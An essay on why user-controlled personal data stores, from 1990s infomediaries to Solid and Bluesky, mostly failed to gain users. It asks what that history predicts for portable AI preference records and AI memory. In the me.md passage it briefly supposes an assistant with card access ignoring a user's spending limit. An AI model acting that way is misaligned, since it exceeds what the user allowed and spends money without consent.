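# Why user-held personal data stores mostly failed and what that predicts for AI

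## What personal data stores are and what an AI preference layer would be

A personal data store is a collection of one person's data that the person controls and can let organisations read. Companies, universities and governments have built them since the late 1990s, under names such as data vault, data locker, personal cloud and, in European policy documents, personal information management system. On the internet, by contrast, each shop, bank and social network usually keeps its own file on each customer, who sees little of it. Some builders of personal data stores wanted privacy, some wanted people to earn money from their data, and others mainly wanted to bring scattered records together where they could be useful.

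Few of these services found many users. In *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures*, Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues (2012) looked back on more than a decade of attempts and found "little adoption". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reported in *Personal Information Management Systems* (2020) that a market dominated by a few large technology companies was still holding the stores back. The idea has returned because AI assistants now retain information about their users between conversations, and several research groups and companies want people to keep that information themselves. How much the earlier record can tell us about these proposals depends on how closely they resemble personal data stores, so it helps to follow some data through an ordinary store first.

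### One customer's address and purchases

Suppose Joan keeps her new address and a list of her purchases from the past five years in her data store. She typed in the address herself, which makes it provided data. Adding the purchases takes more work because the shops hold the records. She can download them shop by shop, or connect her data store to her accounts where a shop allows it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives her a right of data portability, which lets her take her data out of one service and use it in another. But *Personal information management systems* (Janssen, Cobbe and Singh, 2020) points out that this right covers only data she provided, and only where the shop relied on her consent or a contract with her to process it.

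It is debatable whether a purchase list is something she provided. It could be called observed data, since the shop recorded what she did, but *Personal Data Stores (PDS)*, a research review by Fallatah, Barhamgi and Perera (2023), counts online transactions as data that people volunteer. The shop will also have inferred data about her, such as a guess that she is about to have a baby, and the portability right does not cover inferred data.

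The store may be a box in the user's home, an app on her phone or rented space in the cloud. Cloud hosting was by far the most common form when Janssen and colleagues wrote. The hosting company does not need to be able to read the data. In SCL's *Personal Data Stores*, the chairman of Mydex, a British social enterprise, explains that only the individual holds the encryption key. A store can combine purchases from a dozen retailers, giving the user a view that none of those retailers has. In *A 10 Point Primer on Personal Data* (2023), Mydex CIC expects such combined records to lead to new kinds of service.

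A furniture shop needs Joan's address to deliver a table, and would like to see her past furniture purchases so that it can suggest chairs. Inrupt's *Access Requests and Grants* documents how such requests work in a real system, using a photo printer as its example. Inrupt sells server software for Solid, a data store project led by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. The shop's software sends a request that lists the files it wants, whether it wants to read or change them, and the purpose. Joan approves or refuses. If the shop requests her address and purchases separately, she can share only the address. Her approval creates a grant with a start date and an expiry date. Inrupt notes that permission for a folder extends by default to everything inside it, so Joan could share more than she intends.

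Once Joan has granted access, the shop's computer requests her address, and her server checks the grant before answering. She can later look up who has read what, and the EDPS counts this record among the basic features of these systems. Many data stores also offer a more cautious option, where the shop supplies a small program that runs inside the data store and sends out only a result. The shop might learn that Joan "has bought a dining table since 2024" without ever receiving her list of purchases.

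### What withdrawal cannot undo

A year later Joan revokes the grant. The next time the shop requests her address, the server denies access. The copy from last year is still in the shop's customer database, and the courier may have one too.

No store on the market has a general technical way to control data once it has left the store. *A Blockchain-driven Architecture for Usage Control in Solid* (Basile, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2023) notes this limit in Solid. Solid users reached the same view in a forum thread, *Revoking data access*, where one replied that after copying "it all hinges on trust". Narayanan and colleagues call the problem "downstream abuse" and find it in almost all designs of this kind.

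Researchers have tried to attach rules to the data itself. Slabbinck, Termont and colleagues (2026), in *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access*, built a prototype in which an owner can write a duty such as "Delete after 24 hours". The prototype cannot directly monitor whether the recipient complies, because the recipient gets an opaque access token without seeing the rule, and the protocol provides no way to send back proof of deletion. Basile and colleagues would address this by making every recipient keep the data in a sealed part of its own hardware, which deletes the data on schedule. That could work in a market where every member agrees to install the hardware, but a furniture shop with an ordinary customer database seems to have less reason to do so. The EDPS had hoped in 2020 that advanced systems might supply "reliable evidence" that a service had stopped using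 someone's data, but Slabbinck and colleagues still list the enforcement of such duties as future work.

Article 7 of the GDPR, *Conditions for consent*, also lets Joan withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make the shop's earlier use of her data unlawful. She can ask the shop to erase its copy, but the right to erasure has conditions, and the shop may have to keep her invoice for the tax authorities. Conclusions the shop has already drawn from her data may remain after the data is erased. The data store therefore gives Joan firm control over future access to her data, but she has to rely on the law and the shop's honesty for data the shop has already read.

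Some of the data is also about other people. Her husband lives at the same address, and the purchase list includes presents for friends. Janssen and colleagues found that designers had given little thought to what such people might want.

### Self-hosted stores, infomediaries and social networks

Joan's store is one of several kinds of personal data store. Narayanan and colleagues classify them by whether users host the data themselves or leave that to someone else, and by whether the data is for social life or for purposes such as commerce and health.

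| | Commerce, health and similar uses | Social networking |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-hosted** | Personal data store; vendor relationship management | Distributed social network |
| **Outsourced** | Infomediary | Federated social network |

An infomediary is a company that holds people's data for them and deals with marketers and other firms on their behalf. Some early infomediaries had customers enter their data by hand, while other companies recorded what their customers did online, and some paid them for it. In vendor relationship management, the customer rather than the seller keeps the records and uses software to negotiate with sellers over access. The aim is much the same as an infomediary's, but a software agent does most of what the company would have done.

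In a federated social network, independent operators run servers that exchange messages under common standards, as email providers do, and each user picks an operator. In a distributed network, users' own devices pass messages among themselves without such operators. Both belong to this history because they also try to move personal data out of a single company's control. But a list of friends is a different product from a purchase history, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

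Narayanan and colleagues offer the table only as a rough guide. Self-hosted and outsourced are two ends of a spectrum, and they found no agreed definition of "personal data store". Usage has since drifted further from their categories, because most products called personal data stores now run in somebody else's data centre. Such a product can look much like an infomediary. In practice, the two differ in who can read the data and who decides when it moves.

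### Holding data and directing it

The table doesn't show whether Joan needs her own copy of her purchase records. She could instead leave them with the shops and tell each shop who may see them.

The identity entrepreneur Drummond Reed (2010), in *Out with "Personal Data Store", In with "Personal Data Service"*, wanted to rename the field because "store" suggests a warehouse, whereas he had in mind a service that assembles a person's data on demand from wherever it is best kept. In *The Difference Between a Personal Cloud and a Personal Data Vault*, Reed (2012) went further, arguing that keeping all of one's data in one location is "neither practical nor desirable" and that people want a single point of control. Slabbinck and colleagues also separate storage from control in their software, where one server keeps the data and another, which can belong to a different party, decides who gets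 it.

A person holds data when it sits in a place they control, and directs it when it sits elsewhere but moves on their instruction. If Joan holds her purchase history, she needs storage, backups and security, and her copy is out of date as soon as she buys something. Even a perfect archive on her laptop is no use if no shop will accept it. If she directs the data instead, the record stays current and someone else looks after it, but she depends on the shop to follow her instructions. If the shop goes bankrupt or changes its policy, she has nothing left to direct.

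Directing also has to mean more than having a settings page. *Essential Characteristics of a Personal Data Store* (Windley, 2010) describes a workshop where someone asked why Facebook did not count as a personal data store, since it stored personal data and let users share it with apps. One answer was that Facebook could change the terms whenever it liked. Another participant, Mary Hodder, compared Facebook to a bar and a proper data store to a bank, because a bar offers plenty to do but its owner has no duty to look after the customers' interests.

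### A preference record for AI assistants

To plan a meal or write a letter, an AI assistant needs information about what the person likes, wants and will not put up with, and has little use for five years of receipts. A user-owned preference layer is a record of a person's preferences, goals and context that the person controls and that more than one AI system can read. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called the Human Context Protocol, and contrasts it with current practice, in which companies infer preferences from behaviour on their own systems.

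The record can be very plain. Joan's might look like this:

```
Diet:            Vegetarian. Allergic to hazelnuts.
Writing style:   Short paragraphs. Formal with strangers.
Spending limit:  Ask me before any purchase above 40 euros.
Avoid:           Don't bring up weight or calories.
```

She asks one company's assistant to plan a dinner for six and order the ingredients. It reads the lines on diet, spending and topics to avoid, then suggests a menu with no meat, hazelnuts or calorie counts. The basket costs 62 euros, so the assistant stops and asks her. The next day she asks another company's assistant to draft a letter to her landlord. It reads the line on writing style and has no need to see her allergy. If she later raises the limit to 70 euros, she edits one line, and every assistant that reads the record after that sees the new figure.

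An experimental protocol called me.md, still a draft, is close to this. It keeps the record in a text file on the user's own computer. An agent (an AI system that can take actions for its user) may read the parts that apply to its task. It may also propose additions, such as a new taste for oat milk, but nothing enters the file until the user agrees. The designers also insist that knowing a preference is different from having permission to act on it. This matters for Joan's spending limit, because the limit is only an instruction, and an assistant that already has her card details could overlook it. The project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub showed a single star, the site's mark of interest from other users, so me.md is evidence of what people can build but provides little evidence of demand.

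Everything in Joan's record is provided data, but some proposals also include inferred data. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), which came out of a workshop with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud division, gives the example of a pupil who takes her learner profile with her when she changes mathematics services. The profile contains her goals and preferred style of explanation, but also scores such as 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. The first service inferred those scores, and the second has to work out what they mean in its own curriculum, whereas a service can use a record of someone's diet without this step.

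Here too, a user can direct data without holding it. The Next Web's *LLMs remember your code, not your life* (2026) describes a set-up in which several assistants access one person's notes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data sources and tools. The notes are in a code repository, Google Docs and Notion. Google and Notion host the notes in the last two, so the user is directing data that those companies hold.

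### Memory that the AI company keeps

AI memory is information about a user that an assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. Most people who have it today have the provider-held kind, where the company that runs the assistant keeps the information. OpenAI introduced the feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, Google followed with Gemini in February 2025, and Anthropic with Claude in September 2025, according to the chronology in Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), *Memory Belongs to the User*.

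Assistant memory is very convenient for Joan because she never has to write a record. She mentions her hazelnut allergy once while asking about a recipe, and the assistant may have it the next time. But if she tries another assistant, it has no information about her. A switching cost is what a user loses in time, money or quality by moving to another service, and accumulated memory adds to it. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues call AI memory the strongest lock-in mechanism ever built into software. They offer no measurement and are promoting their own portable format, so that ranking is best read as advocacy. They do identify two concrete difficulties. Memory systems store information in different forms, from free text to chat logs to networks of linked facts, so even a willing company cannot import a rival's records without loss. Deletion is also hard to prove, because a fact that the user has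 asked the assistant to delete may remain in a search index or a backup.

A user-owned record would remove some of the difficulty of switching assistants, but providers would still keep their own memory of users. An assistant that reads Joan's diet from her file can also store it in its own memory, and it keeps observing her behavior. Her power to revoke access is then limited in the same way as it was with the furniture shop.

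### What counts as failure

A personal data store has failed if few people actively use it, if few organisations accept data from it, or if its operator closes it. Registered accounts that nobody opens do not count as active use. A store can pass one test and fail another. For example, it may have loyal users but no shops that accept their data.

The first two tests are closely linked because a personal data store belongs to a two-sided market. It needs both people with data and organisations that accept it, and each group has little reason to join without the other. It also depends on a network effect, which means it becomes more valuable to each user as more people or organisations use it. A preference record depends on adoption in the same way, since one that only a single assistant can read is hardly better for Joan than that assistant's own memory.

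A personal data store that survives on a small scale should be judged separately from one that closed. Mydex, which Fallatah and colleagues date to 2007, was still publishing its case for personal data stores in 2023, long after many better-known ventures had gone. A service like that may work well for the people and public bodies that use it, and if so it would be wrong to call it a failure for them. But it has not made the personal data store an ordinary way for people to deal with shops, banks and governments, which was the ambition of much of the field.

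## Services launched since the late 1990s and what became of them

### Lumeria and AllAdvantage

The earliest companies in this field were infomediaries that hoped to make money from advertising. Lumeria started in 1998 with a plan for a computer desktop that ran over the internet. According to Broadcatch, a co-founder's history of his own projects, he soon persuaded the company's president that a privacy-minded infomediary would be a better business. ClickZ's *Lumeria Ad Network Lets Users Control Web Ads* describes a service in which users would list their interests in a "SuperProfile" and browse the web through Lumeria's server, which would replace the original ads with the kinds they had chosen. When the article appeared, the public launch was still months away. The co-founder left in 1999, citing "irreconcilable differences".

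The law professor Eric Goldman looked up Lumeria and four of its rivals in January 2005, and as far as he could tell, all five were out of the business (*Infomediaries*). Lumeria's website was still up, but nobody seemed to have updated it since 2000. Lumeria had bought one of the rivals, InterOmni, and another company had bought PrivacyBank. The web addresses of the other two, PrivaSeek and @YourCommand, had lapsed and passed to new owners.

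AllAdvantage grew much larger because it paid people to join. It opened a website in April 1999, before it had a product, and had 24,000 sign-ups by the second day. The company raised $175 million, according to Paleo Ad Tech's *45. Jim Jorgensen* (2023), which draws on an interview with a co-founder. In August it released the Viewbar, a strip across the screen that tracked the sites a member visited and displayed ads. Members earned an hourly fee plus commission on anyone they recruited. Membership reached about 8 million, but on average about 20% of members were active.

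Advertisers paid AllAdvantage little, although in theory they would pay well for an audience whose online activity the company knew. The company admitted in a filing that substantially all the ads it sold in 1999 and early 2000 were "not highly-targeted", so advertisers were mostly buying space on a screen. Revenue per active user peaked at just over $2 in March 2000, when each user cost the company $10. Some of the activity was also fake, since free programs such as FakeSurf could imitate a person browsing and collect the fee.

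The company closed the Viewbar in February 2001. In a farewell message reproduced in Internet News' *All Over at AllAdvantage* (2001), it blamed advertising and capital markets that had "changed so fundamentally" that the scheme could not go on. There is some truth in this. *AllAdvantage*, a Stanford business school case by Hellmann, Mariani and Spenner (2001), reports that the banks preparing the company's share offering pushed it towards a plan that would burn $600 million and take three years to reach a profit. The stock market then fell and the company had to postpone the offering. ClickZ's *All Over at AllAdvantage* adds that the company cut its payments and later offered sweepstakes entries as an alternative to cash, and that each change annoyed members.

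The gap between $2 and $10 already existed at the top of the boom, so the crash better explains when AllAdvantage ran out of money than why it needed so much. Its members had also joined for the payments, so their number is weak evidence that people wanted control of their data.

### P3P

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a web standard that people could use without handing their data to an intermediary. The World Wide Web Consortium recommended it in April 2002. A website published a machine-readable file listing what data it collected, why, who would receive the data and how long the site would keep it. Users set their preferences once in the browser, which compared them with the file on each visit. If a user had refused to let sites record their browsing habits, the browser could reject a cookie (a small file that a site uses to recognise a visitor) meant for that purpose,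 or warn the user before they continued.

Most websites never published a P3P policy. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found one on only 15% of the top 5,000 sites in 2006. Writing the policy took work and no law required it. Users also had reason to doubt these policies, because the standard included no way to enforce them and the United States had no general privacy law to hold a site to its promise. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had criticised P3P as too complicated for ordinary people before it was finished.

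Browser makers were no keener. Opera held off in 2001 because it doubted how well P3P would protect privacy. Mozilla supported parts of it for a few years but had removed the code by 2007. During the discussion about removing it, an engineer at IBM, which had written the first implementation, recalled that IBM and Netscape had wasted "immense amounts of time" on a proposal that everyone thought was bad. Internet Explorer was then the only major browser that supported P3P, and it used the standard only to decide which cookies to block. The consortium formally retired P3P in 2018.

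P3P is probably the closest ancestor of the AI preference record, since in both, a person writes down preferences once for software to read. It was free, backed by the web's main standards body, and built into the most popular browser of its day. It still ran into the two-sided problem, because browsers could do little for users when few sites had written policies, and sites had little reason to write policies that visitors rarely looked at. Even when everything worked, the user got only a blocked cookie or a warning message.

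### Google Health and Microsoft HealthVault

Health records looked more promising, because patients have obvious uses for them and the records are scattered across hospitals, pharmacies and laboratories. Microsoft opened HealthVault in October 2007, and Google Health followed in 2008. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Health to Shut Down 1 January 2012* names the Cleveland Clinic, the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics among Google's more than two dozen partners. Google Health therefore began with a group of large organisations that had agreed to take part, which most personal data stores never get.

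Google announced in June 2011 that it would close Google Health on 1 January 2012 and delete any remaining data a year later (Google, 2011). The service had attracted "tech-savvy patients and their caregivers" and some fitness enthusiasts, but Google had found no way to get millions of people to use it daily. Daily use by millions was Google's own standard, and a smaller company might have kept the service running for the users it had.

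Google reported low use without explaining it, but others have offered several explanations. Adam Bosworth, who started the project, said in Xconomy's *Why Mint.com for Health Is a Terrible Idea, and How Keas Pivoted* (2011) that there was "nothing actionable in it" and that people who saw all their health data in one place just felt confused. He also recalled that Google's co-founder Larry Page had disliked the idea. Bosworth left in late 2007, before the launch, so he is only a partial witness.

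His next company, Keas, was a rough test of the explanation, because it did give users something to act on. It sent them plans with reminders and advice tailored to their health goals. Consumers would not pay for the plans. Keas then sold them to employers, whose employees joined in large numbers but soon dropped out. Useful advice does not seem to have been enough to hold people's attention either.

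Data quality was another problem. In *Gimme My Damn Data (and Let Patients Help!)*, Dave deBronkart, a patient who had moved his hospital record into Google Health, describes how the hospital had been sending billing codes, which show what a hospital charged for but not always what the patient has. The hospital stopped after the story made the national news, although some users complained because they had found the codes a helpful starting point. HealthVault first put incoming data in a holding area where the patient could check it. DeBronkart thought this much more sensible, but it gave the patient more work.

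According to press reports that IEEE Spectrum collected at the time, Google Health was hard to use and Google could not make money from it. A former manager said the idea "did not have a compelling consumer proposition".

Microsoft kept HealthVault running for another eight years. Sean Nolan, who worked on the service, explained why in TNW's *Microsoft's Sean Nolan on electronic medical records* (2013). He called any attempt to solve consumer health apart from the care system "a well-trodden failure", and argued that Microsoft had an advantage over Google because it already sold to hospitals. He hoped that within five years doctors would get a patient's details directly from HealthVault.

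In the same interview he described an obstacle that good relations with hospitals could not remove. A hospital could use HealthVault to follow the blood sugar readings that diabetic patients take at home, and step in early when something was wrong. The patients would be healthier, but the hospital would have paid for new staff and software and lost the income from their visits. Under the American system of paying for each visit, a hospital could therefore lose money by accepting the data, even if more patients used HealthVault.

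In April 2019 Microsoft told users that it would close HealthVault on 20 November and delete their data. Microsoft gave no reason in the text of the email that MobiHealthNews quotes. MedCity News' *Microsoft HealthVault is officially shutting down in November* (2019) points to the lack of a sustainable business model and to lost connections with companies such as the exercise-tracker maker Fitbit. Microsoft had said in 2010 that it expected no profit from HealthVault and valued it for the company's image. The only user figure in these reports is "millions", from the head of a company that was offering to take over the accounts.

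### Health records that people did use

The online record offered by Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare organisation, was popular with patients in the same years. *Rapid progress or lengthy process?*, a review of such systems, reports that 27% of Kaiser's 8.7 million patients had registered by June 2008. Just over 62% of those, or about 1.5 million people, used the online services at least twice in six months. They could see test results, order repeat prescriptions and email their doctors. HealthSpace, a British public service whose basic account patients had to fill in themselves, was less popular.

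Kaiser already had the records and employed the doctors, so its patients did not have to assemble their records or persuade doctors to read them. *Support for Sustainable Use of Personal Health Records* distinguishes more generally between stand-alone records, which their owners must keep up to date, and records tied to a hospital's system, which update automatically at each visit. However, Kaiser's patients did not control the system as the owner of a personal data store would. Michael Jackson, a manager at Intel, suggested in CRN's *Why Did Google Health Fail?* that people want access to their records without full responsibility for them, and the Kaiser figures fit that view.

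Apple Health Records, launched in 2018, is closer to a true personal data store. It brings records from different hospitals together on the patient's iPhone. It began with 12 health systems and later had more than 500, according to *Early Adopters of Apple Health Records at a Large Academic Medical Center*. That study lists low trust, a lack of perceived usefulness and poor integration of hospital data among the barriers that Google and Microsoft had faced. Apple benefited from newer standards for exchanging health data and from a device that patients already carried, according to MedCity News. But the number of health systems supplying data is weak evidence of how many patients look at it or share it.

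### Personal and digi.me

Personal, a company in Washington, tried to build a single store for all kinds of personal data. It started in 2009 and raised $30 million from investors including AOL co-founder Steve Case, who had already led Revolution Health, a health portal that opened in 2007 and lasted only a few years. Personal launched its Data Vault in November 2011. The vault encrypted sensitive data with the user's password, which the company did not keep, so anyone who forgot the password lost that data. A CNET reviewer saw from the start that it would be difficult to get people to trust a new company with sensitive information and to spend time typing in enough of it to make the vault useful.

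In 2013 the company added Fill It, which completed online forms from the data in the vault. This avoided the two-sided market problem, because the software filled in forms that schools, banks and clinics had already put online and didn't need their agreement. The company eventually indexed more than 500,000 forms, but in May 2016 it turned to TeamData, a product that helped colleagues store and share passwords and other sensitive information at work. Fill It may have saved people too little time, especially since browsers could already fill in a name and address for free.

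*Personal Data Stores in the Enterprise (collaboration and ownership)* contains Tarik Kurspahic's notes from a workshop session he ran with Shane Green, Personal's co-founder. They described several failed attempts to win over consumers. Companies were easier to persuade because they knew their sensitive data was poorly protected. Kurspahic and Green hoped employees would get used to a data store at work and then want one at home. The notes mention reasons for the consumer failures but do not list them.

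Personal merged with the British company digi.me in August 2017, and TeamData became a separate business. digi.me had begun in 2009 as SocialSafe, an app that collected a person's social media posts and pictures. Daily Research News Online's *Personal Data Sharing App Digi.me Raises Growth Funds* (2016) reports that it had more than 400,000 users in 140 countries and had raised £7.1 million since 2009, with the reinsurer Swiss Re leading the latest round. In July 2016 digi.me was still only planning to let people add health and financial data and share it with businesses, so these users had used it to gather their own posts.

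The company did not want to hold the data itself, and said its app "simply aggregates, normalizes and encrypts" information, which the user then stores wherever they like (Fortune, 2016). digi.me (2017) presented the merger as a way for companies to request data directly from individuals and so reduce their legal risk. Its founder, Julian Ranger, told City A.M.'s *Digital Innovators* that he expected worldwide adoption, with governments, banks and insurers building thousands of applications on digi.me.

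Instead the company became insolvent and went into administration on 22 September 2021, according to *Appointment of Administrators* (2021) in The Gazette, Britain's official public record. Two days earlier, its directors had joined the board of a new company called Innovate.Me, which took the digi.me name in December. Ranger formally notified creditors that he intended to carry on the business, in The Gazette's *Moratoria, Prohibited Names and Other* (2021). He and the chief executive left the board in August 2022, when two Australian directors joined, according to the Companies House register. In October, World Data Exchange (2022), a Sydney firm, announced that it had completed its purchase of digi.me. The second company went into liquidation on 22 November 2023, according to The Gazette's *Appointment of Liquidators* (2023).

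These notices give dates and names but no causes. One clue is that the buyer's announcement describes digi.me as a platform that helps businesses and governments develop applications. By then digi.me, like Personal before it, was seeking its income from organisations.

### Mydex, the Hub of All Things and Solid

Mydex has outlived most of these companies by staying small. Endole's *Mydex Data Services Community Interest Company*, a business directory entry, lists it as still active in 2025, with fewer than ten employees and turnover below £1 million. Unlike Personal, it has no venture investors expecting rapid growth, because a community interest company exists to serve a public purpose and the law restricts what it can pay out. A business of that size can probably survive on a handful of contracts, but it can't have many paying customers.

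The Hub of All Things (HAT) began in May 2013 as a British academic project with £1.2 million of government money, according to Dataswyft, the company that grew out of it. Its founders, from six universities, included economists, management researchers and computer scientists, and they wanted to design a market for personal data as well as the technology. Each person would legally own a small server that apps could connect to with permission, and a separate foundation would regulate the market. The HAT launched in February 2016, and Dataswyft raised £1.8 million from investors in September 2019.

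Dataswyft describes its network as growing in finance and health but does not say how many users it has. It says its academic partners had more than $31 million in research grants in 2021, many times what investors had put in two years earlier. The grants may have covered much besides the HAT, but research funders still seem to have been more willing than customers to pay for this kind of work.

Tim Berners-Lee described the idea behind Solid in a 2009 design note, where he imagined storage as a commodity that any application could use. The project secured funding in 2015, and its developers call each user's store a "pod". Muni Town's *Personal data storage is an idea whose time has come* concludes that Solid has not reached mainstream adoption on the web, and that Inrupt, its main financial sponsor, has concentrated on selling to large organisations. Muni Town prefers a different technology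 but calls Solid an excellent idea.

Solid's developers have found a new use for it in AI. *#TheWeekinData*, the newsletter of the Open Data Institute (a British non-profit), advertised an event in February 2026 that would include a roadmap for 2026 and news of work to build Solid into LibreChat, an open-source program for chatting with AI models from various companies. The aim is to let people keep their chat history private and take it with them. Solid is therefore still being actively developed more than a decade after its first funding, but we don't yet know whether anyone will use the LibreChat integration.

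### Bluesky's data servers

The AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky, has spread much further than Solid. It stores each user's posts, likes and follows in a repository that belongs to that user, on a Personal Data Server. Other services can read the same repository, and users can move it to another host. According to Muni Town, the network has more than 30 million people.

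People join Bluesky to read and write posts, and they get a personal data store with their account even if they never wanted one. They don't have to enter any data first, and apps can read the data from the first day. Muni Town recommends an explainer of Bluesky's protocol that never uses the term "Personal Data Server", apparently because it sounds too technical.

The figure of 30 million doesn't show how many people have chosen where to keep their data, and Muni Town gives no count of accounts outside Bluesky's own servers. It expects most people to keep relying on some institution's cloud service. Groups such as Blacksky already offer an alternative, and Muni Town hopes cooperatives will do for data what credit unions do for money. For users who stay with Bluesky, the benefit is the option to leave, which may matter a lot if the company later behaves badly but makes little difference to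 daily use.

People already share posts, likes and follows with others, so Bluesky's growth is little evidence that they would put medical records or bank statements in a data store.

### Outcomes side by side

A dash in the table stands for a missing figure or reason.

| Service | Start and backing | Reported use | What became of it | Reason its own people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumeria | 1998 | — | Website apparently unchanged after 2000 | — |
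| AllAdvantage | 1999; $175 million | About 8 million members, 20% active | Closed February 2001 | Fall in advertising and capital markets |
| P3P | 2002; World Wide Web Consortium | 15% of top 5,000 websites in 2006 | Retired 2018 | Bad proposal, according to an IBM engineer |
| HealthVault | 2007; Microsoft | "Millions", according to a partner | Closed November 2019 | — |
| Google Health | 2008; Google | Limited groups of enthusiasts | Closed January 2012 | Use never became widespread |
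| Personal | 2009; $30 million | — | Turned to workplaces 2016, merged 2017 | Consumers hard to win over |
| digi.me | 2009; £7.1 million by July 2016 | More than 400,000 in 2016 | Insolvent 2021, sold 2022, successor in liquidation 2023 | — |
| Mydex | 2007 | — | Active, fewer than ten staff | — |
| Hub of All Things | 2013; £1.2 million grant, later £1.8 million from investors | — | Dataswyft reports growth | — |
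| Solid | 2015; later Inrupt | No mainstream adoption | In development; Inrupt sells to organisations | — |
| AT Protocol | Bluesky | More than 30 million people | Active | — |

### What post-mortems can show

People who ran these services tend to blame outside causes. AllAdvantage blamed the markets, Nolan blamed the way Americans pay for healthcare, and Personal's founders found consumers hard to persuade. Each may well be right, but founders have investors and reputations to protect, and managers who want to keep a project alive have a reason to see its troubles as temporary. Bosworth is the exception. After he had stopped working on the product he started, he said that nobody would want it.

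Comparisons with other companies are more informative than explanations of this kind. Goldman took his five infomediaries from a February 1999 news article, published before anyone knew how they would do, so he couldn't have selected them for their failure. He also looked for related businesses that had survived the dot-com crash and found several shopping comparison sites, including Shopzilla and PriceGrabber. These sites sent customers to merchants and generally ranked the merchants by how much they would pay.

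Their survival suggests that the crash alone did not cause the infomediaries to fail. It also fits one of Goldman's guesses, that a company ends up serving whoever pays it. He wrote that his own clients would start out wanting to protect their customers' privacy and later look for ways to make money from the data. Consumers may have sensed this and kept away. He also considered that people might care less about privacy than they say, or that there was no profit to be made. He admitted that he could not decide between these explanations, and five companies are too few to settle the question.

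*The Identity Trade* (2019), by the communications scholar Nora Draper, is a history of the firms that sold privacy to consumers. Draper too relied partly on company insiders, since Publishers Weekly mentions interviews with Lumeria's founder, Fred Davis, and Personal's general counsel, Josh Galper. But she follows a whole industry over time, which makes it easier to see when companies changed what they were selling. A reviewer quoted by the bookseller The Nile describes the change as one from "protect your privacy online" to "cultivate your personal brand". Personal also changed its product when it moved into workplaces. A company that changes course in this way may never publish an account of why its original idea failed.

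Survivors are missing from the record for a different reason. The end of HealthVault made the news in 2019, but a company like Mydex, with a few staff and steady work, gives journalists little to report. A history built from press coverage will therefore overstate how much of the field has failed. Company websites have the opposite bias, because a firm such as Dataswyft has an incentive to describe its network as growing.

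User numbers are the weakest part of the evidence. Most count people who signed up, which can be far more than the number who used the service regularly. If 20% of AllAdvantage's 8 million members were active, that was about 1.6 million people, close to Kaiser's 1.5 million active users, although Kaiser had less than a third as many people registered. These are the only two services here with a figure for active use, and neither was a store that people controlled themselves.

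## Theoretical explanations of the failure

AllAdvantage, Google Health and Personal offered different things and had different backers, but their failures may have had common causes. Narayanan and colleagues listed many possible causes, from hosting costs to the number of decisions users face, and did not think any one was decisive. Some would hold back any personal data store, while others depend on the store's purpose or size.

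### The cold start

A two-sided market can leave a data store with no users and no services, as a simple model with invented figures shows. Suppose each service that accepts data from the store is worth $1 to a person, and setting up the store takes time and trouble that she values at $10. Each user is worth $0.50 to a service, which has to spend $50,000 to connect its systems.

- A person joins if $1 × the number of services is more than $10, so she needs more than 10 services.
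- A service joins if $0.50 × the number of users is more than $50,000, so it needs more than 100,000 users.

A store that starts empty stays empty because nobody gains by joining first. A store that has attracted some users and services can also stall. With 6 services and 60,000 users, the next user would get $6 of benefit for $10 of trouble, and the next service would get $30,000 of benefit for $50,000 of trouble, so neither joins. With the same product but 20 services and 200,000 users, joining is worthwhile for both, and the store keeps growing.

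In *Are Personal Data Stores about to become the NEXT BIG THING?* (2018), Irina Bolychevsky and Simon Worthington reviewed six providers, including Solid, Mydex and digi.me, and described the same deadlock. They also thought the stores gave people few new abilities and made familiar tasks harder, which in the model means a smaller benefit per service. If each service is worth only 5 cents to a person, she needs more than 200 of them before she joins.

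Platforms usually solve this problem by paying one side to join and recovering the money from the other. Jullien's *Competition in Multi-sided Markets* (2011) analyses how a newcomer can use this "divide and conquer" strategy against an established platform. In the example, the store could pay the full connection costs of 11 services for $550,000, and each person would then get $11 of benefit for $10 of trouble. Personal raised $30 million, so it could have afforded this many times over. But if each service gave a person only 5 cents of benefit, the same tactic would cost more than $10 million.

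The cold-start problem explains the failure of small ventures better than the failure of rich ones. Google Health opened with more than two dozen partners and still attracted few regular users, which suggests that each connection was worth little to most people. AllAdvantage paid its users instead, but they cost it more than advertisers would pay.

Markets of this kind don't have to fail. *Chicken & Egg* (Caillaud and Jullien, 2003) models competing online intermediaries whose customers can use several at once, and shows that efficient outcomes can emerge, along with some inefficient ones. A shop can likewise accept data from a personal data store without giving up its other sources, but if it keeps collecting the same data itself, the data store is less valuable to it.

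### Pooled data and economies of scale

Narayanan and colleagues list several functions that are hard or impossible without a view of many people's data, including spam filtering, fraud detection, search and recommendations based on what similar customers bought. An email provider, for example, can guess that a message is spam if it arrives in 10,000 inboxes, but a server that holds one person's mail receives only one copy. A large company can also spread the cost of hosting, software development, security and advertising over more users.

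Decentralised systems may also be slower, and Google found that an extra delay of a tenth of a second made people search less. When a connection between machines fails, the system has to either return a copy that may be out of date or not answer.

These are serious handicaps for a social network, but a shop that wants Joan's address needs nobody else's data. Most data stores run in the cloud, so they can also rent cheap hosting. Some could offer recommendations, because many stores support what Janssen and colleagues call collective computation, where an app runs on many people's stores and combines the results.

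### Standards and path dependence

The different makers of stores and services have to agree on formats, which takes time. Facebook could release a new feature in days or weeks, while web standards took far longer. Developers of decentralised social networks had several competing standards just for identifying a user. Narayanan and colleagues found that even a short status update written on one network could look garbled on another. Purchase histories require similar agreement, such as on whether a sofa that Joan returned still counts as a purchase.

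Standards also let more people use compatible products and protect buyers from being left with one that nobody supports. Narayanan and colleagues advised designers to keep to a few features and thought decentralised microblogging was within reach because its posts were mostly public text. Bluesky's later growth fits that advice. A simple data store needs much less agreement than an ambitious one, which slow standard-setting can delay for years.

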